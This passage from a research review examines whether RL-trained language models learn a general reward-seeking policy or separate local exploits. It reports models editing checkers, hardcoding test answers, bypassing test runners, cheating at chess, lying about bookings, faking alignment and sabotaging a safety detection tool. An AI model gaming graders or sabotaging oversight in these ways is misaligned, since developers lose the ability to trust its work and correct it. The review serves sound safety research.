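| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the model represented the force, as in Newton's account, and given 100, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise. Both descriptions are compact, and which one the model learned depended on how much history it was given. Being able to read a quantity off a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, but the experiment makes it hard to argue that transformers can't learn a compact law. It also suggests that the form in which a model encounters its graders could affect whether it learns a general rule about them.

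### Counting arguments

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as one that starts from a space containing many more Xs than Ys and concludes that we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith uses one to argue that scheming is plausible, because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest behavior. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize.

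One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. An astronomical number of functions give the right answer to all 992 problems, and almost all of them are wrong on nearly every other problem. Yet networks trained on such problems do generalize. Another experiment showed that networks can also reach bad solutions. Researchers deliberately produced networks that classified their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training instead found a solution that was 98.5% accurate on new data, even though some of the bad solutions were close to it.

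Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The argument from many exploits compares the lengths of policies rather than the number of each kind, so it doesn't use this principle. Counting would favor local exploits, because there are far more possible lists of tricks than general rules. An objection to counting therefore helps the case for a general rule, if anything.

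Some commenters replied that counting is sound if we give simpler functions more weight, because more settings of a network's parameters produce them. This version affects the comparison between the list and the rule. Suppose writing down one local exploit exactly takes 200 bits, but 2^120 variants with slightly different triggers would have scored just as well in training. If each variant has a probability of 2^−200, together they have a probability of 2^−80. The exploit then effectively takes 80 bits, and the break-even point rises from 20 exploits to 100 if nothing else changes. The general rule also has variants, which would lower the break-even point again by an unknown amount.

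Belrose and Pope also object to simplicity arguments, and their criticism applies more directly here. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, it is just another word for "likely." Otherwise, we have to look at training's actual biases. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. This could favor a broad habit, such as making work look finished, over a precise general rule, under which adding one test can change the output from an exploit to honest work.

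Their parody of simplicity arguments is a weaker objection because it leaves out the information needed to store the memorized answers. They argue that simplicity would predict memorization, since a network that has memorized its training data could do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. But storing the answers to the 992 sums, at about 14 bits each, takes roughly 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition needs. The parody works against an argument based only on the simple part of a policy, but the argument from many exploits also includes the list of memorized answers.

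An agent in one game had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. According to one commenter, researchers got the agent to go for the coin by moving it to random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. A policy of running right, with a separate exception for each altered level, could also have fit that training.

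## Does a wider variety of tasks tip the balance?

A model could also end up with a general grader-exploiting policy because it learns that policy sooner than a set of local exploits, whether or not training prefers short policies. The argument from novelty in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that a general inclination gets stronger in every environment, while each local habit gets stronger in only one. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, formalizes this argument in a toy model.

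### Two routes to a reward

The toy model divides an AI's attempts at a task into two kinds. In some, the AI reasons about how the grader will score it and acts on that reasoning. In the others, it relies on local skill, meaning what it has learned about this particular environment. Because local skill can include exploits, such as a habit of copying leftover solutions, the toy model is about when training produces reward-seeking, not exploitation in general.

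Let p be the chance that the AI reasons about reward, a its average score when it does, and b its average score when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of a number that training adjusts. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If p = σ(z), then z is the log-odds of p, or ln(p/(1 − p)).

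Gradient ascent changes z in proportion to the slope of R with respect to z. By the chain rule, this slope is the effect of p on R, which is a − b, times the slope of the sigmoid, which is p(1 − p). So

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = λₚ · p(1 − p)(a − b).

The same steps give the growth of the two scores:

d/dt ln(a/(1 − a)) = λₐ · p · a(1 − a)

d/dt ln(b/(1 − b)) = λ_b · (1 − p) · b(1 − b).

The constants λ, which the essay calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity improves. The mixture formula that Barzdukas and colleagues derived gives the same result for p, apart from a factor of 2 that λₚ can absorb.

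According to these equations, the AI improves a route only by using it. If the AI reasons about reward in only one attempt out of a hundred, training has few chances to strengthen that reasoning, however well the reasoning works.

### Why the better strategy can lose

Suppose all the learnabilities are 1, p = 0.01, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Reasoning about reward doubles the AI's score, but its log-odds grow at only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004. The log-odds of local skill grow at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 60 times as fast. If a stays at 0.8, solving the equations gives a rise in p from 1% to only about 1.01% by the time b reaches 0.8. Reasoning about reward then no longer improves the score, so training stops reinforcing it.

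*Physics of RL* describes two ways in which such reasoning can still win in a single environment. One is a skill gap, where a starts above b and local skill improves too slowly to catch up. The other is a learnability gap, where the two routes start equally good but the AI improves much faster at the reasoning route. With p = 0.01 and both scores at 0.4, the reasoning route would have to be about 100 times as learnable to keep pace, because the AI practices it so rarely.

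### Adding environments

Now suppose the AI trains on N environments at once, and what it learns in one partly transfers to the others. If each environment passes on a fraction c of its own change to every other, and all environments are alike, the growth rate is multiplied by

1 + c(N − 1).

With 100 environments and c = 0.6 for the tendency to reason about reward, the multiplier is about 60, so the log-odds of p grow at about 0.24. If local skill doesn't transfer at all, its rate is still 0.24, about the same.

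Equal starting rates aren't quite enough for reasoning about reward to become dominant. If a stays at 0.8, p is still only about 6% when local skill closes the gap. It would take about 120 environments for reasoning about reward to reach half of all attempts by that point. If skill at using the reasoning also transfers, a rises along with p, and 100 environments are more than enough.

The essay calls the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over the critical diversity. The critical diversity rises as the starting chance of reasoning about reward falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. In the illustration, the log-odds of p grow at a rate proportional to p while p is small, so a tenfold lower starting chance requires a roughly tenfold larger multiplier. With the same invented numbers, the critical diversity is about 12 environments for a starting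 chance of 10%, 120 for 1% and 1,190 for 0.1%.

Real environments differ, so the essay also simulates mixed ones. Each environment has a position in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments falls with the distance between them. The starting chances, starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. The simulations use up to 10,000 environments and three ways of scattering them, including one in a space of 100 dimensions. The slope of critical diversity against starting chance is similar in all three, and the essay does not explain why. Each set of simulations was rescaled to make them comparable, so only the slopes are informative, not the absolute numbers of environments.

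In these simulations, variety favored reward-seeking only when reasoning about reward improved the score on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. In the uniform case, equal transfer would make no difference, because it would speed everything up by the same factor. Mixed environments may differ because a few of them can increase reasoning about reward in the rest. If nine environments start with a 1% chance of reasoning about reward and a tenth starts with 20%, the tenth contributes more to the growth of that reasoning than the other nine combined, given the same skill gap.

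The condition about average scores means that the variety has to include flawed graders. In the running example, exploiting a flawed grader earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6, so reasoning about the grader gains up to 0.4 in each of the five flawed environments. In an accurately graded environment it gains nothing, and it may lower the score by distracting the AI from the task. If it lowers the score by 0.03, the losses outweigh the gains once there are more than 66 accurately graded environments alongside the five flawed ones. With strong transfer, adding more well-graded tasks would then make reward-seeking less likely.

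### What has to transfer

The result depends most on the assumption that reasoning about reward transfers better than local skill. The table below keeps the illustration's starting values, fixes the number of environments at 100, and varies only what transfers.

| What transfers, at 0.6 | Growth of reasoning about reward | Growth of local skill | Local skill grows faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0.24 | 60 times |
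| Only the reasoning | 0.24 | 0.24 | Level |
| Both | 0.24 | 14.4 | 60 times |
| Only local skill | 0.004 | 14.4 | 3,600 times |

In the last row, adding environments makes reward-seeking less likely, because the AI improves at every task before it gets much practice thinking about graders. "Local" skills may well transfer in practice. For example, reading error messages and making work look finished both help in every programming environment.

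A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being reward-seeking. In the equations, p could stand for careful reading of the instructions instead of reasoning about reward. If careful reading raised scores and transferred equally well, variety would favor it just as strongly. The essay acknowledges that the analysis applies to other patterns of thought, including seeking power as a means to another goal. Reasoning about graders has a special advantage only where the grader rewards something that careful work would not produce.

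The tendency to reason about reward may also hardly spread between tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes reasoning, found that training can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining for different problems, rather than converge on one. An AI could likewise learn to think about the grader when it sees a test suite and to rely on habit in conversation. The toy model allows p to differ between environments, but strong transfer pulls the values together. How much exploits transfer in language models is a separate empirical question.

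Training on a wider variety of tasks can also reinforce only policies that the AI has some chance of following. In a larger version of the Alice and Bob experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of six labels and refused the rest. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on three of the labels. It settled on the one policy that answered exactly those three. Its accuracy was roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others. None of the 20 policies answered all six, so the experiment couldn't have produced a general policy.

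In another experiment, they added training environments one at a time. Each question was labeled with a year, and each built-in policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model mostly to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and then training on 2026 questions shifted it to the policy with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Adding environments only moved the cutoff, but here too the researchers had included no policy without a cutoff.

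### Other simplifications

Sorting attempts into two kinds is crude, since an AI may think about the grader for only one sentence of a long attempt. *Physics of RL* also assumes that practice on one route doesn't improve the other, which it calls probably quite unrealistic. An AI that gets better at programming will presumably also write better code while thinking about the tests. In that case, a rises along with b, so the gap lasts longer and reward-seeking wins more easily.

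Spillover in the other direction would strengthen local habits. Suppose the AI reasons that a test checks only one case, so it writes in the expected answer and is rewarded. The training update may also make the AI more likely to give that answer without the reasoning, and after enough repetitions the exploit would become a habit.

Another commenter wanted the toy model to include the effort of learning each skill. This could shift the balance either way. If local skills don't transfer, the AI has to learn new ones in every environment, which favors reward-seeking even if it starts out very rare. But reasoning about reward may itself depend on local skill, such as knowing the format of a score file. The AI then has to learn both, and may do better to put all its effort into the local skill.

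How much a strategy's rarity slows its growth also depends on the training algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the policy's probabilities, a strategy's logit grows in proportion to its reward, regardless of how often the AI uses it. The log-odds of p would then grow at a − b, or 0.4 in the illustration, instead of 0.004. A low starting chance would still delay reward-seeking, but much less, and the plot on logarithmic axes would probably no longer be a straight line.

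### Speed and compactness

The toy model doesn't penalize a hundred separate skills any more than one, so its result doesn't depend on description length. Both routes can also reach a perfect score. As a and b approach 1, the difference between them vanishes and p stops changing. If local skill reached a perfect score first, the AI keeps relying on it.

A preference for compact policies would continue to favor the general rule after the scores were equal. In reinforcement learning, something other than reward, such as weight decay, would have to create this preference. The two arguments therefore lead to different predictions about training that continues after every environment has reached the top score. The starting point also matters a great deal if the outcome depends on which policy is learned first, but less if a preference for compactness has unlimited time to act.

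Experiments on in-context learning suggest that both effects exist and that they set in at different levels of variety. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes small networks that learned to continue sequences from K random processes. A network could memorize all K processes or estimate the pattern from the sequence in front of it. The researchers found two thresholds:

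- Above the first threshold, the general method appears before memorization. It takes about the same number of training steps however large K is, so greater variety seems to help it mainly by slowing memorization down. The researchers explain this threshold as a race between circuits.
- Below the second threshold, the network eventually abandons the general method and memorizes. Above it, the network appears to keep the general method indefinitely, because it can no longer store and retrieve the individual processes reliably.

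When K is between the two thresholds, the general method lasts longer the closer K is to the second threshold. Halving that distance makes the method last about four times as long.

The race resembles the toy model. If developers spread a fixed number of attempts over 100 environments, the model gets a hundredth of the practice at each local skill, but it can practice reasoning about reward in all of them. The capacity limit is closer to an argument about compactness, but it probably matters less for exploits because they take up little of a large network.

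If capacity isn't the constraint, memorization may later overtake a general policy that develops first. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even at high task variety, so a critical level of variety may hold only for a given length of training. Nguyen and Reddy also caution that large models may contain many competing circuits and that memorizing and generalizing are often harder to separate in natural tasks.

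### Where training starts

In July 2026, the alignment research group Geodesic published a toy model of how the starting point determines which strategy wins. The model has one task and a few possible strategies. At each step, training changes a strategy's logit by its advantage times the probability that the AI uses it. As in the mixture formula, the more likely of two equally rewarded strategies increases its lead, which Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

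Chance can also create the lead, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic started two equally good strategies at the same probability, some simulated runs ended up with one and some with the other, depending on which the AI happened to try first. The results varied more with small batches and large updates. Two training runs on identical environments could therefore produce different policies, so one run that ends in reward-seeking is weak evidence of how often others would.

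Geodesic also considers strategies with unequal rewards. In one example, an AI can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully, while an exploit works every time. If both strategies start out equally likely, the AI learns the exploit. If the exploit starts out rare, the AI learns to work faithfully first. But faithful work can't score above 0.8, so the exploit still earns more reward and replaces it if training lasts long enough.

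With only these two strategies and the equation for p from *Physics of RL*, an exploit with a 0.1% starting chance takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts as one with a 1% starting chance. A low starting chance protects less reliably when batches are small, because the AI may try the exploit early by luck and then learn it.

The two toy models differ in whether faithful work can catch up with exploiting the grader. In *Physics of RL*, local skill can eventually earn full reward, so reward-seeking that starts slowly may never take over. In Geodesic's example, faithful work can't catch up, so a slow start only delays the exploit. The same is true whenever a flawed grader rewards something that faithful work can't deliver, such as a booking on a sold-out flight, but a local exploit can earn that reward too.

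Geodesic applies the same analysis to motives. One simulated AI has an aligned motive and a misaligned one that succeed equally often in training but lead to different behavior in a new situation. Runs with different starting mixtures of the two look identical during training, but only those that start with more of the aligned motive behave well in the new situation. Redwood Research's spillway proposal relies on this effect.

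Geodesic leaves the extension to several tasks for later work. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety could make up for a low starting chance of reasoning about reward. At least while such reasoning is rare, a tenfold larger multiplier offsets a tenfold lower starting chance. Pretraining on text about tests and reward functions could raise the starting chance, so fewer environments would be enough.

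The essay proposes testing this with small language models. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about reward improves the score, and fine-tune a model to reason this way often enough for training to strengthen it. They would first train on each environment alone, to measure how quickly the reasoning spreads and how much both it and the local skills transfer to the other environments. Then they would train on progressively larger sets of environments. If the toy model is right, larger sets should reduce the initial fine-tuning needed for reward-seeking to take over.

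## Do learned exploits carry over to new flaws?

Whether variety favors a general policy depends on how far behavior learned in one environment spreads to others. Since 2024, researchers have measured this for exploits by training language models on some flawed graders and testing them on different ones. Exploitation usually spreads to the new graders, but it is often unclear what the model has carried over.

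It may have learned a particular trick that happens to work again. It may have become readier to cheat, so that it now uses flaws it would previously have noticed and left alone. Or it may have learned to search for flaws, which means inspecting an unfamiliar grader, guessing what it misses and trying again when the guess is wrong. The chance that a model exploits a new flaw is roughly

P(exploit) = P(find) × P(use | find),

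where P(find) is the chance that it finds a working exploit and P(use | find) is the chance that it then goes ahead. A learned trick raises P(find) only where the same trick works. Readiness to cheat raises P(use | find), and a habit of searching raises P(find) even for unfamiliar flaws. A list of local exploits contains only tricks, whereas a general grader-exploiting policy needs both readiness and search.

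### Graders described in the prompt

In 2024, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer scored highest, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user had stated. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every question five times, and they fine-tuned it on the best-scoring answers. They tested it on four other flawed datasets, and it exploited the flaws 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in a test about an email assistant to 19 points in a test about choosing between pieces of code.

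The model only had to pick an exploit from a list of options, so the result mostly shows how ready it was to exploit. Some of the increase may also have had little to do with training on exploits. In related experiments, fine-tuning on well-behaved answers usually increased exploitation too, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits led to 1.3 to 2 times the exploitation rate of the best control.

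How well exploits carried over also depended on how similar the tasks were. A model trained only to agree with users' opinions earned more reward on most of the other flawed datasets, but not on the code and email tests, which resembled its training least.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a result similar to the sold-out flight example. Models learned to game the feedback of simulated users, and one that had trained only in an environment about giving advice consistently lied about bookings in a separate environment. The behavior spread this way only in some cases.

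Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. They wrote 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task, from writing poems to coding simple functions. In each one, the user explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on these dialogues.

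GPT-4.1 then exploited scoring rules it hadn't seen. When it could choose who would grade its work, it tended to choose a more lenient grader, and when asked to write its own reward function, it often wrote one that gave the maximum score. It exploited more than both comparison models did on five of seven such tests. These behaviors go beyond repeating a trick, and the single rule would produce them. But the prompts made it obvious how to score well, and the training answers came from another model rather than from GPT-4.1's own attempts. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* likewise reports that fine-tuning on exploits that do minor harm increased exploitation in more harmful tasks. Its prompts also state how the model will earn reward.

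A chess test required more searching, since the model could cheat by analyzing the code that runs the game, finding a weakness and carrying out a plan in several steps. After training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94% of games, even when nobody had suggested it. But when the prompt explicitly asked it to cheat, its success rate fell from 27% before training to 8% afterwards. Taylor and colleagues suspect that training on single replies hurt its performance on long tasks, since a control model trained on ordinary dialogues had a similar problem.

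### Exploits the model has to find

The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. According to its *Investigating reward hacking*, each problem description contains hints written to look like specifications, logs or error messages, and a model could in principle work out the flaw from them. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

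| Model after fine-tuning | New exploits used when asked to look for them | New exploits used without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but they differed greatly in how often they did so without being asked. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used about 70% as many exploits unasked as it did when asked, while the figure for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was under 15%. Asking a model to find exploits both gives it permission to cheat and reveals that there is something to find, so the comparison can't separate readiness to cheat from a habit of searching. Still, it shows that the same training data can produce a fairly general tendency to exploit flaws in one model and hardly any in another.

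Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at using exploits they could already find when asked. In a few cases, they used a type of exploit they had never managed before. EleutherAI had hoped to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning, but Qwen models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

A model may become more likely to cheat without learning many different exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a single environment based on an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but the researchers kept them because they passed the check, as a developer might. The researchers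 then trained the models on new puzzles with reinforcement learning.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, nearly always by altering the check. The researchers then gave it ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, where it could see a few of the tests but couldn't edit them. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that just hardcoded the expected answers rose from 3% to 38%. For a related coding model, the share rose from 4% to 41%.

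The exploit in HumanEval was different from the one the model had practiced. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards, not a specific technique. The cheating rate is a share of passing solutions, so a loss of ordinary coding skill could also raise it. But for that alone to explain the rise from 3% to 38%, honest passing solutions would have had to become about 20 times rarer. Penalizing cheating during the puzzle training also reduced the HumanEval rate, from 38% to 15% with the largest penalty, so rewarding the puzzle exploit evidently helped cheating spread.

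This is some evidence against the view that exploits stay tied to the situations in which they were rewarded. But it doesn't support the argument from many exploits, because one exploit in one environment was enough. Writing in expected answers is also among the most obvious ways to pass a visible test, so the model didn't have to search much to find it.

Exploitation can also spread between code and conversation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to exploit code tests raised its rate of flattering agreement with users from 36.2% to 58.7%. They also found that training on flattery increased cheating on code.

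### Emergent misalignment

Training on exploits can also change a model's behavior when there is no grader. This is a case of emergent misalignment, which researchers first noticed in 2025, when models fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments the company actually used. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, but also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced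 a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

The researchers then tried to correct the model with standard safety training based on human feedback. Afterwards it behaved well in chat, where the correction was taught, but remained misaligned in programming tasks, even though the original bad behavior had spread widely from its source. This difference between contexts is compatible with shard theory. A single rule about graders explains it less well, since many of the bad actions earned no score.

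For the same reason, emergent misalignment is weak evidence for a general grader-exploiting policy. A model that frames a colleague for a crime isn't exploiting a flawed test. This behavior fits better with the earlier idea of a model that keeps acting as a cheat would.

The effect also varies a lot between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems with three possible exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

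Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned models trained with such prompts averaged between 4% and 6.4% across six tests. Two runs of the smaller Olmo that had instead learned about the exploits from invented documents averaged 12.8% and 10%. Most of this misalignment came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can advance its own expansion by falsely accusing a colleague. One run made the false accusation 65% of the time and the other 39%, although they differed only in their random seed.

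One result from these experiments bears on whether reasoning helps exploits spread. In some runs, the training penalized models more heavily for moving away from their original behavior. These models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest solution first. Golechha and colleagues suggest that such a model may have memorized the exploit, and that this could explain why it showed less misalignment elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, since they tried only a few runs.

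*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect with just two exploits. The authors trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the exploits in the prompt. The model soon cheated almost every time. Its misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, then stopped rising once every attempt succeeded, as expected with GRPO. This suggests that further training on solved tasks does little to reorganize what a model has learned.

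Published experiments may also overstate how common emergent misalignment is. One researcher commented online that several private attempts to produce it through reinforcement learning went unpublished because they failed.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting may let developers train a model that learns exploits while limiting what else it learns. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior or describes it as acceptable, and they remove the instruction when people use the model. If the model cheats because the prompt requests or allows it, training should be less likely to make cheating part of the model's general behavior.

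In Anthropic's experiment, prompts that permitted cheating greatly reduced broad misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses permissive prompts when it trains Claude. Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit with a prompt that called reward hacking aligned behavior. Their model learned the same exploits but afterwards behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

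Results elsewhere were weaker. Olmo 7B was most misaligned on two tests after training with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Anthropic notes that it is hard to predict which prompt will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Complex traits may need a very detailed prompt. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, the only prompt that eventually worked in one setting was based heavily on the prompt used to generate the training data.

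Inoculation prompting can change what a model learns from the same exploits and rewards, so neither the number of exploits nor the reward they earn can explain the difference. In the puzzle experiment, it nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction. That model seems to have learned a fairly narrow exploit triggered by the instruction.

Changing what a model says about cheating is not enough to produce this effect. Jose and Stastny also tried synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe their content. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that learned to cheat without training on the documents.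 Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

The method did work when the association was new. When documents had linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way about ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already connected reward hacking with misbehavior too firmly for the documents to undo. If they are right, what carries over from an exploit depends partly on what the model already associates with cheating, and partly on how compactly a policy can represent the exploits.

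### Training on many exploits

The experiments so far either taught exploits through examples or used reinforcement learning with only a few exploits. In June 2026, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov reported a more direct test of the case for one general rule. Partly inspired by Cotra's essay, they trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a large and varied collection of flawed coding environments to see what else a model learns when it learns to exploit the flaws.

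Yudelson and Ivanov didn't tell the models about the exploits, either in prompts or in documents. The models found them during reinforcement learning, helped by a curriculum that the researchers adjusted as some environments became too easy. Earlier experiments had mostly used one to three exploits that always worked on every problem. Here the models needed more than a handful, and many depended on the details of the task, so a model couldn't just memorize them. The researchers expected this to encourage broader learning, because the model would have to reason about each case.

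GPT-OSS-120b sometimes got around this requirement. One set of environments had many tests that it could neither overwrite nor satisfy with prepared answers, so the researchers thought it would have to study each one. Instead, it bypassed the system that ran the tests, and the same trick worked across problems. This made its policy more compact, but the policy still wasn't a general rule about graders, because the trick would fail wherever a different system ran the tests.

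Both models learned to cheat often during training. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, sometimes only after an honest attempt had failed. Kimi was harder to train and never wrote so openly about cheating, though it sometimes took several steps to carry out an exploit.

In new environments, the results were mixed:

| New environment | What the trained models did |
|---|---|
| Coding problems with tests that contradict the task | Cheated more often, and succeeded more often |
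| Chess against a strong program | Cheated more often, and succeeded more often |
| A calculation to speed up with a limited number of processors | Cheated increasingly as training went on, mainly in a way the researchers hadn't expected |
| A task based on log files, similar to some of the training | Did much worse than the researchers had expected |
| A maze whose scoring code the model could find | Rarely looked for the code, but exploited it when they found it |
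| A number-guessing game | Rarely explored, but took the best-rewarded action when they came across it |

In the maze and the guessing game, the models were willing and able to exploit the flaws, so P(use | find) was high, but they seldom found the flaws because they seldom looked for them. In other failures, the models misunderstood what the grader rewarded, or tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped when it didn't work.

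Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models had learned a "toolkit" of strategies and a mild inclination to use it, but no general drive to maximize reward. They argue that such a drive would have increased exploitation fairly evenly wherever there was reward to gain. Instead, exploitation increased most in tasks that resembled the training or made the scoring obvious. The models sometimes invented new exploits, but they hadn't learned to keep probing an unfamiliar grader until they found one that worked.

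A toolkit can account for this pattern with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model knows ten tricks, each of which independently works in 30% of the training environments. At least one of them works in

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

of those environments, so a habit of searching for new flaws can add at most 3 percentage points of success. If each trick works in only 3% of environments of some unfamiliar kind, at least one works in about 26% of them. The model then exploits some new graders and fails on most, even if it tries every trick it knows. Training on many exploits could thus reduce the reward for learning to search, because the growing toolkit already covers most of what training contains.

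The argument from novelty would apply again if developers kept adding environments where the toolkit fails, but we can't tell from the experiment what would happen then.

### How strong is the evidence for a toolkit?

A model with a general policy could still show an uneven pattern, because it would fail when it couldn't work out what the grader misses. The maze counts against this explanation, since the models succeeded on the few occasions when they looked. But the training slightly penalized length, which could have taught them to avoid long explorations even if they had a general interest in scoring well.

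Yudelson and Ivanov mention this possibility and several others. Almost all of their environments involved software, so the exploits may suit software best. They may have trained the models too little, used too few kinds of task or chosen poor settings, especially for Kimi. They also think current models may not generalize well enough to learn a broad drive to seek reward from this amount of training, even though such a drive would have earned substantial reward. A longer or better-tuned run might therefore produce more consistent reward-seeking. Tests that change what a model believes about its grader could more directly distinguish such a drive from a collection of separate exploits.

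A later experiment supports the finding that exploitation spreads unevenly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller model GPT-OSS-20b on some of the same environments. They tested it on altered benchmark problems whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. On short programming problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on bugs in larger software projects and on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, though the model already cheated often on the text tasks before training.

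Khursheed and colleagues also repeated the training on flawed coding environments with models they had first taught a set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on coding problems, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. On the text tasks, however, they continued to cheat less than the model without the rules. This result fits separate, context-dependent influences better than a single policy toward all graders, which should have weakened the rule's effect by a similar amount in both settings.

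### Could variety prevent a single identity?

Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no emergent misalignment. Their models scored close to zero on the tests from Anthropic's experiment, except for one test that the original Kimi also sometimes failed. They also tried to cause misalignment by telling the model partway through training that cheating was evil and absolutely forbidden. Its reward dropped briefly, then recovered as it resumed cheating. It never mentioned the new instruction in the reasoning they read, and its behavior on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

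One explanation they offer is that their exploits were too varied. A model that repeats a few memorized tricks might come to treat cheating as part of its identity. If every environment calls for a different exploit, the model may learn only what to do in each, without forming that identity. This explanation conflicts with the simplicity argument that more exploits favor a single policy. They describe it as somewhat post hoc and hard to distinguish from insufficient training. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, where broad misalignment did appear.

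Two other results weaken the explanation. In the UK experiment, GPT-OSS-120b learned only three exploits and still showed little or no increase in misalignment, so its lack of misalignment doesn't seem to require varied exploits. The model can still become misaligned, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on examples of bad behavior. How a model learns to cheat may therefore matter more than the number of exploits it learns.

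Taylor and colleagues found nearly the opposite relationship between variety and identity. GPT-4.1 didn't become broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned it only on the coding tasks in their dataset, but it did when they used a wide range of tasks, including overoptimized poetry. Perhaps only variety in the kind of task matters, and a hundred different software exploits still teach a model mainly about software. That would explain why Yudelson and Ivanov saw no misalignment, but not why Anthropic, as well as Jose and Stastny, saw it after training on code alone.

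A model could also learn a general policy of exploiting graders without coming to see itself as a cheat. It could exploit every grader it meets without lying to users or sabotaging research, so the absence of broad misalignment isn't evidence against a general policy. It is more relevant that the models didn't search for new flaws, though that result comes from one collection of environments and two models.

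None of these experiments trained copies of the same model on five, twenty and a hundred exploits, with the number of attempts held fixed, and then compared how well they exploited the same unfamiliar graders. If the simplicity argument is right, the model trained on a hundred exploits should search for flaws more persistently than the others, even in tasks where none of the exploits it learned work. If it has only learned a collection of separate exploits, it should do better only where one of them applies.

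## Do trained models act on beliefs about their grader?

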